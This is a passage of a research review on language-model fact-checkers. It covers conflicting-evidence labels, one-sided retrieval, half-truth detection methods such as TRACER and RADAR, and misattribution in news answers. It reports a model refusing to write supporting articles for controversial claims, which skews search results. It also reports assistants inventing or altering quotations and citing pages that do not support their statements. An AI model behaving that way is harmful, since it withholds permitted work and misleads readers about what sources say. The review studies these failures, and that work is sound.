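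A low score could mean that a system never found the conflicting sources. To check this, the organisers had people, mostly members of the competing teams, read the evidence the systems had retrieved and label the claims themselves. The table shows the systems' answers when the reader considered the evidence conflicting or the claim cherrypicked.

| Year | Conflicting evidence/cherrypicking | Not enough evidence | Refuted | Supported |
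|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 36% | 4% | 54% | 7% |
| 2025 | 6% | 6% | 65% | 24% |

These percentages are based on small samples, with only 28 cases in 2024 and 17 in 2025. They still suggest that better searching wouldn't be enough, because the systems usually answered *refuted* even when they had evidence that a human reader considered mixed. The systems also used the label for mixed evidence when they shouldn't have. In the 2024 sample, the reader agreed with 10 of the 24 verdicts that used it.

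### Why the two uncertain labels are hardest

Systems have few examples to learn from. In AVeriTeC's training set, 6.4% of claims are labelled *conflicting evidence/cherrypicking* and 9.2% *not enough evidence*.

The labels are also disputed. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 verifier errors from four datasets. Both judged 38% of these to be annotation mistakes or debatable cases rather than real errors. Models are imperfect judges of this, and these two agreed only moderately, but some of the cases are convincing. In one, the annotators labelled a claim about a company's lobbying as *conflicting* although their evidence gave only one side. Most of the debatable AVeriTeC cases were on the boundary between *conflicting* and *refuted*, where a claim is wrong but has some support.

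AVeriTeC's labelling procedure probably removes some claims with conflicting evidence. Two annotators label each claim separately, and if they disagree, two more label it. If the second pair also disagree, the organisers discard the claim. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but claims with mixed evidence seem especially likely to divide annotators.

The scoring also gives developers a reason to make their systems pick a side. In the 2025 test set, 71.9% of claims are *refuted* and 1.7% are *conflicting evidence/cherrypicking*, a ratio of about 42 to 1. A verifier that maximises accuracy should therefore choose *conflicting* over *refuted* only if the evidence it sees is at least 42 times as likely for a conflicting claim as for a refuted one. Evidence is rarely that clear, and several teams, including Papelo, barred their systems from using the rare labels.

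On their own, language models may use labels for missing or conflicting evidence too often. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge 500 AVeriTeC claims from memory. It labeled 235 *not enough evidence* and 33 *conflicting evidence/cherrypicking*. A system built on the same model, with retrieved evidence and a verdict model trained on AVeriTeC, used each label only 12 times, although the annotators had used each for at least 35 of the claims. The retrieved evidence must explain some of the drop in *not enough evidence*, but the training probably also taught the system to avoid rare labels.

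To save time, a 2025 system from the team EFC could assign either of the two uncertain labels based only on how similar the retrieved passages were to the claim, without a language model reading them. It scored zero on both labels. Similarity scores can miss a conflict between sources because two passages that contradict each other can be equally similar to the claim.

### True, false and conflicting numerical claims

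Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because systems also do badly where the label is common. In 2025, the annual fact-checking competition CheckThat! included a task in which systems label claims with numbers or dates as true, false or conflicting. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) defines a conflicting claim as one whose evidence is ambiguous, partially supportive or contradictory. In the English test set, 664 of 3,656 claims (18%) have this label.

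The best team's macro F1 was 0.60 in English and 0.50 in Spanish. The same team scored 0.96 in Arabic, but the Arabic test had no conflicting claims. V and colleagues give this as one reason for the difference. The Arabic claims may also have been easier in other ways.

V and colleagues don't report scores by label, but Heil and Pramov (2025) do in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025*. Their system, which came fourth of ten in English, had an F1 of 0.80 on false claims, 0.39 on conflicting ones and 0.38 on true ones. They found that the wording of true and conflicting claims overlaps a lot. They attribute this partly to how the dataset's creators converted fact-checkers' ratings, since some claims rated "mostly true" became *conflicting*. A verifier that calls such a claim true is marked wrong, although its mistake is small.

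The 2026 competition reused claims from 2025 but changed the task. Each claim came with several chains of reasoning written by a language model, and systems had to rank the chains and derive a verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.89 on false claims, 0.72 on true ones and 0.13 on conflicting ones when the system followed the best-rated chain. A second method, which added up the ratings of the best five chains for each verdict, raised the F1 on conflicting claims to 0.18. The two years' tasks differ too much to measure progress, but these results show that a system can do well on true and false claims and still do very poorly on conflicting ones.

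### The 2026 comparison across datasets

Usmanova and colleagues tested eleven methods, including random guessing, on four datasets. These are some of the methods' F1 scores on AVeriTeC. They trained DistilRoBERTa, a small, older language model, on only the text of the claims.

| Method | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence/cherrypicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
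| DistilRoBERTa, claim only | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, retrieved evidence | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Sanctuary, retrieved evidence | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| CTU AIC, retrieved evidence | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The model that scored best on conflicting claims saw no evidence, so it must have relied on patterns in how people word such claims. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3.1 70B did better on supported and refuted claims but got no conflicting claims right. ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about climate change, also has a label for conflicting evidence, and no method scored above 0.18 on that label.

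Newer models may handle conflicting sources better. Usmanova and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. Given the annotators' evidence, it reached 87% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.71. The best older system, which had to find its own evidence, had a macro F1 of 0.48. If Claude had scored zero on one of the four labels, it would have needed an average F1 of 0.95 on the other three to reach 0.71. It therefore probably got some claims right under every label, though a sample of 63 can't contain many claims with conflicting evidence.

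### When the most relevant source is wrong

A verifier may also fail to notice that a source is wrong. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, took fact-checking articles about false claims, had a model remove the sentences that revealed the verdict, and then damaged the rest in various ways. With the undamaged English articles, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered *refuted* 80% of the time. Deleting some of the sentences most similar to the claim reduced this to 56%. Altering details in such sentences reduced it to 22%, and heavier alteration reduced it to 17%. In German, the lighter alterations reduced accuracy from 71% to 31%, but replacing the same share of sentences with random ones reduced it only to 67%.

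A false statement on the right subject therefore did much more damage than a missing or irrelevant one. But a person who had only the altered article might have been misled too, and we usually want a verifier to follow the evidence. The lighter alterations left much of each article intact, so some articles must have contradicted themselves. For those, *Conflicting evidence* might have been a sensible answer, but Shah counted it as wrong. The test also gave the model no second, reliable source to prefer. The result mainly shows how much a model's verdict depends on what the search returns.

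### One-sided searches

Searching for a claim's own words tends to find people repeating the claim. V and colleagues give the example of a social media post claiming that the CDC, the American public health agency, "quietly deletes 6,000 COVID vaccine deaths from its website". The post exaggerated a clerical correction. Pages that use the word "deletes" are probably repeating or discussing the accusation, while an official notice would be more likely to mention a data correction. Akhtar and colleagues searched for 20 AVeriTeC claims using only the claims' text and found complete evidence for 6. With a long list of other queries, many based on the annotators' questions and answers, they found it for 19.

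Poor search results can make a model less accurate than no search at all. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 81% of the 63 AVeriTeC claims from memory, but on only 38% when Usmanova and colleagues gave it three passages chosen by matching keywords. Letting the model ask for a second search raised its accuracy to 48%. The model may have remembered published fact-checks of these claims, but the passages still led it to abandon many correct answers.

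Models can also introduce a slant when they write search queries. HerO, the system that came second in the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, has a model write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim and then looks for real passages that resemble them. If the imaginary articles treat the claim as false, the search may favour passages that do the same.

Bakke and Heggelund tested this with a smaller version of HerO, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 claims. They told the model to write articles that supported the claim, refuted it or gave a balanced view, and left the rest of the system unchanged.

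| Instruction | Labelled supported | Labelled refuted | Claims with a refusal | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HerO's usual prompt | 142 | 334 | 5 | 0.52 |
| Support the claim | 162 | 314 | 94 | 0.48 |
| Refute the claim | 142 | 330 | 2 | 0.49 |
| Give a balanced view | 141 | 334 | 2 | 0.52 |

The instruction changed the search results considerably. Bakke and Heggelund measured the overlap between two searches by dividing the number of documents both found by the number at least one found. The overlap was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting versions. If both searches return the same number of documents, about 59% of each list also appears in the other. The refuting and balanced versions overlapped more, at 0.56.

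The verdicts changed much less. Even the instruction to support the claim moved only a net 4% of claims from *refuted* to *supported*. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the verdict model may rely on a few key passages, or that the different documents may contain much the same information.

The totals may make the verdicts look more stable than they were, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. One claim linked the Republican politician Matt Gaetz to a company that paid $75 million over hospice fraud. The correct label was *refuted*, because the owners had sold the company in 2004, nine years before the lawsuit. The refuting and balanced versions produced this label, the supporting version produced *conflicting evidence/cherrypicking*, and the usual prompt produced *not enough evidence*, even though the top passages were largely the same in all four.

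The refusals are a more worrying sign of one-sidedness. Llama 3.1 8B refused at least once on 19% of claims when told to support them, but on only 0.4% when told to refute them. For example, it refused to write an article supporting the claim that 5G causes COVID-19. Refusing does little harm when the claim is false, but some controversial claims are true, and a system like this would search less thoroughly for evidence supporting them. The model is old and small, and newer ones may refuse less often or on different topics.

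### Five reports or one report five times

Even a search that finds both sides can return many copies of the same report. News agencies sell one story to hundreds of outlets, and websites rewrite each other's articles. A verifier that counts results can therefore count the same source many times.

The error is easiest to see with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose the odds are 1 to 1 before the search, and a certain kind of report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One such report multiplies the odds by 3. Five reports by journalists who each checked the claim independently give

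3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243,

so the odds are 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. Now suppose that one journalist checked the claim and four websites copied the report. The copies would have appeared whether the claim was true or false, so each of them multiplies the odds by 1:

3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3.

The odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. Real cases are often in between. A reporter who starts from an agency story but also calls the minister's office adds some independent evidence, though less than a completely separate investigation would.

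When sources conflict, counting copies of one report as independent evidence can reverse the verdict. Suppose five copies of a report support a claim and two independent reports contradict it. The odds start even, and each independent report multiplies or divides them by 3. A verifier that treats all seven as independent calculates 243 ÷ 9 = 27, or 27 to 1 in favour. Correctly counting the five copies as one report gives 3 ÷ 9, or 3 to 1 against.

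Verifiers often retrieve repetitive evidence. In the 2024 AVeriTeC evaluation, readers gave 74 of 278 sets of evidence one of the two worst marks for repetition. The organisers had removed duplicate web addresses from their collection, but the same story can appear at many addresses. That year's scoring even rewarded repetition slightly. The baseline system's score rose by half a percentage point when Schlichtkrull and colleagues submitted each piece of its evidence three times.

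## Why do models rate half-truths as true?

Even with accurate sources that all agree, a verifier can pass a misleading claim because it checks only what the speaker said. Hillary Clinton once said that the rise in a typical family's energy costs, $2,300, was about three times the family's savings from President Bush's tax cuts, $744. The division is correct, but PolitiFact found the comparison too selective because she apparently set a single year of tax savings against a rise in energy costs over a longer period. A verifier can miss this kind of cherry-picking by the speaker because it can confirm both amounts and the division, and no source will contradict them.

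The false part of a half-truth is the conclusion listeners draw from it. A verifier that checks only whether the evidence supports the literal statement does not test that conclusion.

### Claims that follow from the facts but mislead

The problem is clearest in systems that translate a claim into formal logic and test whether it follows from known facts. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which such a system has one fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10%, and checks the claim "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%." The claim passes because, in logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true. But most people who hear the claim will conclude that tariffs for other countries may go up too, and the system has no evidence of that.

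Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the conclusions people would probably draw from a claim, then checking each one. If three of four pass, the claim scores 0.75. They haven't tested the idea, and it would work only if the model listed conclusions that people really draw.

A language model that reads the claim directly isn't bound by formal logic and can detect what the claim implies. Whether its verdict reflects that implication depends partly on the prompt and the labels. A prompt that asks whether the evidence supports the claim encourages a literal answer, and none of FEVER's three labels fits a half-truth. Adding a label may not be enough, since *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that models under-use verdicts that don't take a side, even when their instructions allow such verdicts.

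### Presented evidence and hidden evidence

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines a half-truth by the evidence it leaves out. In its example, a politician says that unemployment is at a 50-year low and that this proves the government's economic policies are working.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Presented evidence | Evidence that the claim states or clearly implies | Unemployment fell to 3.5%, the lowest in 50 years |
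| Hidden evidence | Relevant evidence that the claim doesn't mention | Hospitality and retail gained many jobs |
| Intent, or implied message | The conclusion that the claim is likely to convey | The government has made the economy succeed |
| Critical hidden evidence | Hidden evidence that would significantly change how plausible the message is | Most new jobs were part-time or gig work, and the figures no longer counted many discouraged workers |

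A half-truth is then an accurate claim that leaves out critical evidence. Leaving out the hospitality jobs does no harm, because knowing about them wouldn't make anyone doubt the message.

The example is easier to check than most half-truths because the politician says outright that the policies are working. A verifier that splits claims into parts could check that assertion separately. If the politician had given only the unemployment figure, the verifier would have had to infer the claim about the policies.

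### How PolitiFact-Hidden was labelled

Tang and colleagues built PolitiFact-Hidden, a dataset of 14,994 claims with PolitiFact ratings, to test verifiers on half-truths. They kept True as *true*, merged Mostly True and Half True into *half-true*, and merged the three lowest ratings into *false*. The test set has 93 true claims, 406 half-true ones and 1,501 false ones.

The evidence comes from PolitiFact's articles. The researchers removed the paragraphs that explain the ruling so that a verifier couldn't read the answer in them. GPT-4o mini then judged whether each remaining sentence was relevant and whether the claim already contained its content. A measure of text similarity helped with borderline cases. People who inspected 50 samples agreed with 88% of the labels.

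GPT-4o mini also wrote each claim's implied message, using PolitiFact's ruling as a guide, and filtered the messages for quality. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 and confirmed 92% to 99% of the model's favourable judgments, depending on the criterion. But a message counted as plausible as long as the claim didn't contradict it, and nobody asked listeners what they had understood.

### TRACER, step by step

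TRACER, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, re-examines a verdict that another verifier has already given. They illustrate it with a claim by Mitt Romney, "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." HiSS, a verifier that splits a claim into parts and checks each one, had labelled it true. TRACER then works as follows:

1. A small language model marks each evidence sentence as presented or hidden.
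2. A version of GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on the dataset's messages, infers what the claim implies. Here it concluded that the claim blamed Obama's economic policies for rising prices.
3. A model writes one to three yes-or-no questions about that message and turns them into assumptions that the message depends on. For Romney's claim, one might be that prices rose unusually fast under Obama.
4. A model judges whether the message would become less likely if each assumption were false. TRACER discards the assumptions that make no difference.
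5. TRACER searches the hidden evidence for sentences that support or contradict the remaining assumptions. It found that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush.
6. A model reads this evidence together with the original verifier's reasoning and chooses a label again. It changed *true* to *half-true*. If TRACER finds no critical hidden evidence, the original label stands.

The fourth step is called causality analysis. If Z is the message and A is an assumption, the prompt asks for the change in the probability of Z when A is set to false:

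ΔP(Z | do(A = not A))

The model answers with one of three letters, meaning no change, more likely or less likely, rather than calculating this probability. The step is therefore only as accurate as the model's judgment.

Romney's claim is also a poor example of a half-truth, because it was partly wrong as well as incomplete. He made it at the Republican convention in August 2012, and Jacobson (2012) checked it for PolitiFact in *Mitt Romney says utility prices have risen under Barack Obama*. Of the six kinds of utility Jacobson checked, electricity, heating oil, propane, and water and waste services had become more expensive since 2009, but natural gas and telephone services had become cheaper.

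Jacobson's article, which supplied TRACER's evidence, already contained the comparison with Bush. Picking out a fact that a journalist has found is much easier than realising that an earlier president's record matters and going to look for it. Tang and colleagues also present this claim as a test example, although it predates the 2020 to 2025 range they give for their test claims. If the test set includes other old claims, the models may have seen PolitiFact's rulings on them in training.

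### How many half-truths did TRACER find?

Tang and colleagues added TRACER to HiSS, which ran on GPT-3.5, and to a plain prompt that told GPT-4o mini to reason step by step. Both models are now old.

| Verifier | Half-truths found | Half-true verdicts that were right | F1 on half-truths | Accuracy on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 37.9% | 53.7% | 0.444 | 78.3% |
| HiSS with TRACER | 66.8% | 55.3% | 0.605 | 81.9% |
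| Step-by-step prompt | 63.8% | 45.0% | 0.528 | 76.3% |
| Step-by-step prompt with TRACER | 79.3% | 48.5% | 0.602 | 78.5% |

With TRACER, HiSS found about 271 of the 406 half-truths, up from 154. It also wrongly labelled about 219 claims *half-true*, up from 133, which is about three more wrong labels for every four extra half-truths it found. Overall accuracy still improved, though labelling every claim in this test set false would have been 75% accurate.

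The plain step-by-step prompt without TRACER found almost as many half-truths as HiSS did with TRACER. HiSS's 37.9% therefore reflects that verifier and model, not a general limit on what language models can detect.

### Looking harder produces false alarms

The researchers also added TRACER's components to HiSS one at a time. The last column follows from the two before it.

| Version | F1 on half-truths | Macro F1 | Average F1 on true and false claims |
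|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS alone | 0.444 | 0.594 | 0.67 |
| With the implied message | 0.509 | 0.647 | 0.72 |
| With the message and all assumptions | 0.612 | 0.617 | 0.62 |
| Full TRACER, with assumptions filtered | 0.605 | 0.657 | 0.68 |

Inferring the message helped on every measure. Adding the assumptions gave the best score on half-truths but lowered the average score on true and false claims by about ten points, because the system now flagged critical omissions where there were none. Filtering the assumptions recovered most of that loss. The full version still did worse on true and false claims than the version that only inferred the message, so part of the gain on half-truths came from trading away performance on those claims.

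Models seem to find fault readily when asked to. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models were told to review statistical claims "for any statistical issues", and all six criticised every valid claim. Asking a model what a politician left out could easily have the same effect, since there is always something to mention.

### Is a Half True rating the same as a half-truth?

PolitiFact gives Half True to several kinds of claim, including claims that mislead by omission and claims that are partly false. In *Half-truths fill the air*, Adair (2012) reports that Half True made up 22% of PolitiFact's national ratings but 32% of its ratings of campaign ads. One of Romney's ads said that Obama had refused seven times to stop China's cheating. Obama had chosen not to act on currency manipulation, but the ad left out his other action on trade, which makes it a half-truth in the usual sense. One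 of Obama's ads said that Romney and his running mate, Paul Ryan, had both backed proposals to outlaw abortion even in cases of rape or incest. This was accurate for Ryan but not for Romney, and a verifier could discover the error without inferring an unstated message.

PolitiFact-Hidden counts Mostly True claims as half-truths, which adds a different kind of error. A verifier that calls such a claim true is scored as missing a half-truth, even though its mistake is small at most. Tang and colleagues don't report how many of the 406 test claims were Mostly True, so it is hard to tell how many of the misses matter.

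Some half-truths were probably labeled *false*. PolitiFact's definition of Mostly False, which refers to ignored critical facts, is very close to the researchers' definition of a half-truth. The researchers reason that Mostly False claims involve conflicting evidence, but a verifier that labels one *half-true* may be applying their definition correctly and still be marked wrong.

Whether a claim counts as a half-truth under this definition also depends heavily on how broadly the model states the claim's implied message. Suppose a president says that unemployment is 4%. If the message is that few people who want a job lack one, only a few facts about how the rate is measured could be critical. But inflation, public debt and wages could be critical too if the message is that the president has run the economy well. A model that infers sweeping messages will therefore find half-truths nearly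 everywhere. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a claim can be vague or carry several messages at once, but TRACER judges each claim by a single message.

### A debate between a politician and a scientist

TRACER needs evidence that already contains the omitted facts. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RADAR, a method intended to avoid this requirement. The team, which includes two of TRACER's creators, presented it at the EMNLP conference in October 2026. RADAR retrieves 20 passages and gives them to two copies of a model. One plays a politician and makes the most persuasive case the evidence allows for the claim. The other plays a scientist and looks for missing context. They argue for up to three rounds, and a third copy judges the claim true, half-true or false.

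After each round, the system uses two numbers to decide whether to stop the debate. The first is the judge's probability of "stop" minus its probability of "continue", and the second is the probability of the label the judge rates most likely. The debate ends early only if both numbers reach their thresholds. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the thresholds were 0.2 and 0.9, so a debate would continue if the top label's probability was only 80%, even when the first number was high enough. Nearly all of that model's debates ran to the end.

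For example, someone claimed that the boxer Wladimir Klitschko had auctioned his 1996 Olympic medal to raise money for the children of Ukraine. He did so in 2012, but the claim suggested he was responding to the war that began in 2022. A single model rated the claim true, and a debate between an advocate and a critic reached the same verdict. In another debate, a politician and a scientist both accepted that the sale was real, but the scientist stressed the timing, and the judge answered *half-true*.

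The table shows how three systems judged the 406 half-truths, all using Qwen 2.5 7B and retrieved evidence. FIRE alternates between searching and judging, and D2D stages a debate between fixed sides for and against the claim.

| System | Half-truths called true | Half-truths called half-true | Half-truths called false | True claims called half-true (of 93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | 155 | 126 | 125 | 9 |
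| D2D | 71 | 175 | 160 | 39 |
| RADAR | 45 | 260 | 101 | 31 |

FIRE rated 38% of the half-truths as true, while RADAR rated only 11% as true. But D2D and RADAR both rated more half-truths as false than as true. Verifiers can therefore also be too harsh on half-truths, and a system designed to argue may be more likely to make that mistake.

Only 48% of RADAR's half-true verdicts were right. Most of the wrong ones were on false claims, which dominate this test set, but RADAR also rated a third of the true claims half-true. Mislabeling true claims would matter more in ordinary use. If a politician made 1,000 statements, of which 700 were true, 200 half-true and 100 false, then at the same error rates RADAR would give the half-true label to 233 true statements, 128 half-true ones and 17 false ones. Only about 34% of those verdicts would be right.

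It is also unclear how much the debate helps models detect omissions. On the full test set with Llama 3 8B, it raised F1 on half-truths from 0.448 to 0.567. On a sample with 50 claims of each label, F1 on half-truths was 0.600 with a single model and 0.602 with two debaters, while F1 on false claims rose from 0.707 to 0.815. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the gain on the full test set came from no longer confusing false claims with half-truths. Adding a third debater, a journalist, left F1 on half-truths almost unchanged at 0.601 and cut F1 on true claims from 0.468 to 0.300.

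When the researchers supplied all the evidence, RADAR's F1 on half-truths was 0.611, about the same as the 0.615 for HiSS with TRACER. With retrieved passages, RADAR's F1 fell to 0.565. Those passages came from a fixed collection that probably included PolitiFact's own evidence, so finding the missing context on the open web is likely to be harder.

### Putting the missing fact into words

Two other systems compare a post or article with news reports published in the days before it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, point out that omissions range from harmless summarising to deliberate manipulation. Their system, OmiGraph, uses a language model to suggest a reason for each omission, such as playing down a political motive.

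*Latent Causal Void* (Li, Jian and colleagues, May 2026) has the model itself write out the missing fact. The system retrieves three articles from the previous week. Llama 3.1 8B compares each sentence of the post with each article and writes a short phrase naming a fact the sentence lacks, or indicates that nothing is missing. A second, trained network uses these phrases to label the post real or misinformation.

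This raised macro F1 over OmiGraph's published score by 2.56 points in English and 2.84 in Chinese. Removing the phrases but keeping the links between sentences and articles lowered the score by about three points, so the wording of the missing fact seems to help. However, the published English accuracy is higher than the F1 scores for the two labels allow, so the exact numbers may not be reliable.

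The result is also weak evidence about half-truths in politics. The labels don't distinguish posts that omit facts from posts that invent them, so the system could score better without catching more omissions. The English posts average fewer than two sentences, and a post that short leaves out almost everything in a news article. A list of missing facts is useful to a reader, but someone still has to decide which ones matter.

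### Who decides which omission matters?

Deciding which facts matter can be political even when every fact is accurate. For Romney's claim, TRACER selected electricity prices, which had risen by 11% in three years under Bush and by only 2.4% in three and a half years under Obama. Other comparisons in Jacobson's article point the opposite way. Heating oil had fallen slightly under Bush and then risen by 62% under Obama, and propane had fallen by 15% and then risen by 24%. Romney's campaign said he had meant electricity prices, which was a good reason to choose them. But a verifier that chose heating oil would have found support for the message that Obama was to blame. Jacobson also writes that international markets affect energy prices, which weakens any attempt to blame or credit a president.

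In January 2026, Trump claimed that household utility bills had risen "over 30%" under Biden. Axios' *Power prices are rising* (2026) responded that electricity prices had gone up 4.7% after adjusting for inflation. The adjusted figure shows whether electricity became more expensive compared with other things, while the unadjusted one is closer to what people notice on their bills. A verifier that treats inflation as critical context will rate such a claim as much less accurate than one that doesn't, and both approaches are defensible.

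Human fact-checkers face the same problem. PolitiFact thought that Obama had overstated his administration's role in raising oil production, "but not wildly so", and rated his claim Mostly True. It rated Romney's claim about utility bills Half True. The ratings may well be consistent, since some utility prices had fallen, but fact-checkers still have to judge how much exaggeration is too much. TRACER's training passes such judgments on to the model, because its examples of implied messages come from PolitiFact's rulings.

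RADAR also instructs its judge to consider whether a claim fits "common sense and universal human values" and how it would affect families and communities in practice. Neither consideration has much to do with whether the speaker left out an important fact, and people of different parties would judge both differently.

Neither the TRACER study nor the RADAR study reports errors by party, so it isn't known whether these systems are stricter with one party. Researchers could test this by taking claims with the same structure and omission, changing only the speaker's party and the president being blamed, and counting how often the verdict changes.

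## How do models credit words and evidence to the wrong source?

A verifier can find the right facts, weigh them sensibly and still name the wrong person or publication as their source. Misattribution is a particular problem in politics because many political claims are about who said something.

Many of the documented cases come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, so the models are well behind current ones, but the kinds of error are still useful to know.

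### Five kinds of misattribution

| Error | Example from the EBU study |
|---|---|
| Wrong speaker | Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called the country's minerals deal "balanced and fair". ChatGPT credited the words to President Zelensky, although the page it cited named her. |
| Invented or altered quotation | In an answer about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, Gemini quoted a description of him as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU". The phrase isn't in the source it cited. |
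| Reported view credited to the reporter | Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among Orbán's critics. SVT had only reported other people's criticism. |
| Wrong publication | Gemini credited Radio France for an answer about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk, but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. |
| Real citation that doesn't support the statement | Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal". The *Tagesschau* page it cited doesn't do so. |

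Readers can catch an invented quotation fairly easily by searching the cited page for the words, but a real quotation credited to the wrong speaker is harder to catch because the words are on the page and readers have to notice who said them.

Altered quotations range from trivial to serious. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had actually said, "It's a very stupid thing to do," and several news outlets had summarised this as criticism of a "stupid" trade war. The meaning is nearly the same, but readers expect quotation marks to contain the exact words. In another answer, ChatGPT changed the meaning. It wrote that the French party leader Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when its source had suggested that he lacked preparation.

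A model can also mislead readers about a speaker by not identifying them. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, describes an answer in which Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on why Zelensky doesn't wear suits. The answer didn't mention that this person was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

In 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, the quotation had a significant accuracy problem. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which also quoted least often. This implies a rate of roughly 10% for ChatGPT and Perplexity together.

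### Did the minister say it, and is it true?

Checking a claim of the form "X said Y" means checking both whether X said it and whether Y is true. If a post claims that the finance minister said the deficit had halved, a model has to check whether the minister said so and whether the deficit did halve.

| | The deficit has halved | The deficit hasn't halved |
|---|---|---|
| The minister said so | The quotation and the figure are both right | The post accurately reports a false statement |
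| The minister didn't say so | The post credits the minister with a true statement she never made | The quotation and the figure are both wrong |

A single verdict of "true" or "false" works only when the two answers agree. When they differ, the verdict depends on which question the verifier answered, and the reader may not be able to tell which one that was.

The most likely mistake is to treat proof that someone made a claim as proof that the claim is true. A search for the minister's claim about the deficit will find reports of the speech, each containing the claim. A verifier that checks whether its sources contain the claim will label it supported. Copilot made a similar mistake when the Canadian broadcaster Radio-Canada asked it how Trump had calculated his tariffs. It presented the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

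When a post quotes a minister as saying that the deficit has halved, a verifier may check the deficit but not the quotation. If the deficit has halved, the verifier may call the post true without checking whether the minister said so. If it hasn't, a verdict of "false" may lead readers to think the quotation was invented, which would wrongly clear a minister who did make the false claim.

A politician's statement is usually weak evidence for its own content. Suppose the minister would announce a halved deficit with probability 0.9 if it had halved and 0.6 if it hadn't. Her announcement then multiplies the odds by

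0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5.

If the odds were even before the speech, the probability that the deficit has halved rises only to 60%. Ten newspapers reporting the speech make it almost certain that she said the deficit had halved, but their reports are no further evidence that it has.

A model can also mistake a publication's lack of coverage for a denial. Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Musk had made a Nazi salute and told it to use the broadcaster's website. Perplexity found no coverage there and concluded that, according to the site, Musk had not made the salute. The site hadn't taken a position on it.

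### How the errors arise

Outside testers can see a product's errors but usually not what caused them, so any explanation of a particular error is partly a guess. At least four mechanisms are plausible.

The first reason is that a language model generates likely text, and some names are much more likely than others. Reports on the minerals deal must have mentioned Zelensky far more often than Svyrydenko. When a model writes "said" in an answer about Ukraine, his name is therefore a likely next word, and the model may write it even when the source names Svyrydenko as the speaker.

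Retrieval can also separate a quotation from its speaker. Search systems usually cut long pages into passages and give the model only the best matches. Suppose an article headlined "Governor defends new toll" reads:

*The governor opened the meeting by defending the toll. The mayor was the next to speak.*

*"It will cost every family in this city $900 a year."*

If the text is split between the two paragraphs, a search for the cost of the toll may return only the quotation and the headline. The governor is then the only person the model can connect with the quotation, so it credits her with her opponent's argument. The winning AVeriTeC system of 2025 makes this error less likely by including the text around each passage, but the speaker's name can be many paragraphs away.

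Models can also confuse who said what when they merge several documents into one summary. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found that ChatGPT credited Yle reporter Janne Toivonen with writing that Orbán had restricted media freedom and weakened the independence of the judiciary. The cited article doesn't mention weakening the judiciary. Many other articles about Orbán do, so ChatGPT may have combined several articles and credited the result to Toivonen. In an answer about why Ukraine can't join NATO, Perplexity gave arguments from both sides of the war without making clear which side made which.

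Finally, a system may write its answer first, then compare each sentence with a set of pages and cite the closest match. That page may contradict the sentence. Yle's journalists used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support it. For a question about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The rest included articles on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak.

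### Can models tell who said something?

*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (Berman, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) is the most detailed recent test of attribution. It introduces AttriBench, two overlapping tests with nearly 8,000 quotations each. One has equal numbers of quotations from Black and white men and women, and the other from Asian, Black, Latino and white authors. Because models identify famous authors more easily, the researchers also matched the groups for fame, measured by the number of Google results for each author's name.

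They gave the quotations to 11 models, without web search and with step-by-step reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. In one prompt, they asked directly for the author. On the first test, GPT-5.1 got 26.7% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well. At least six of the 11 models got less than 10% right. Nearly 3,000 people wrote the quotations, so these scores are far better than chance, but they are low for models that readily name an author.

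The other prompt asked only for a brief summary of the quotation's original context. This is closer to a user asking a chatbot to explain a remark, and it lets the model leave out the author. The published figures imply the following results for two models.

| Model | Right name | Wrong name | No name |
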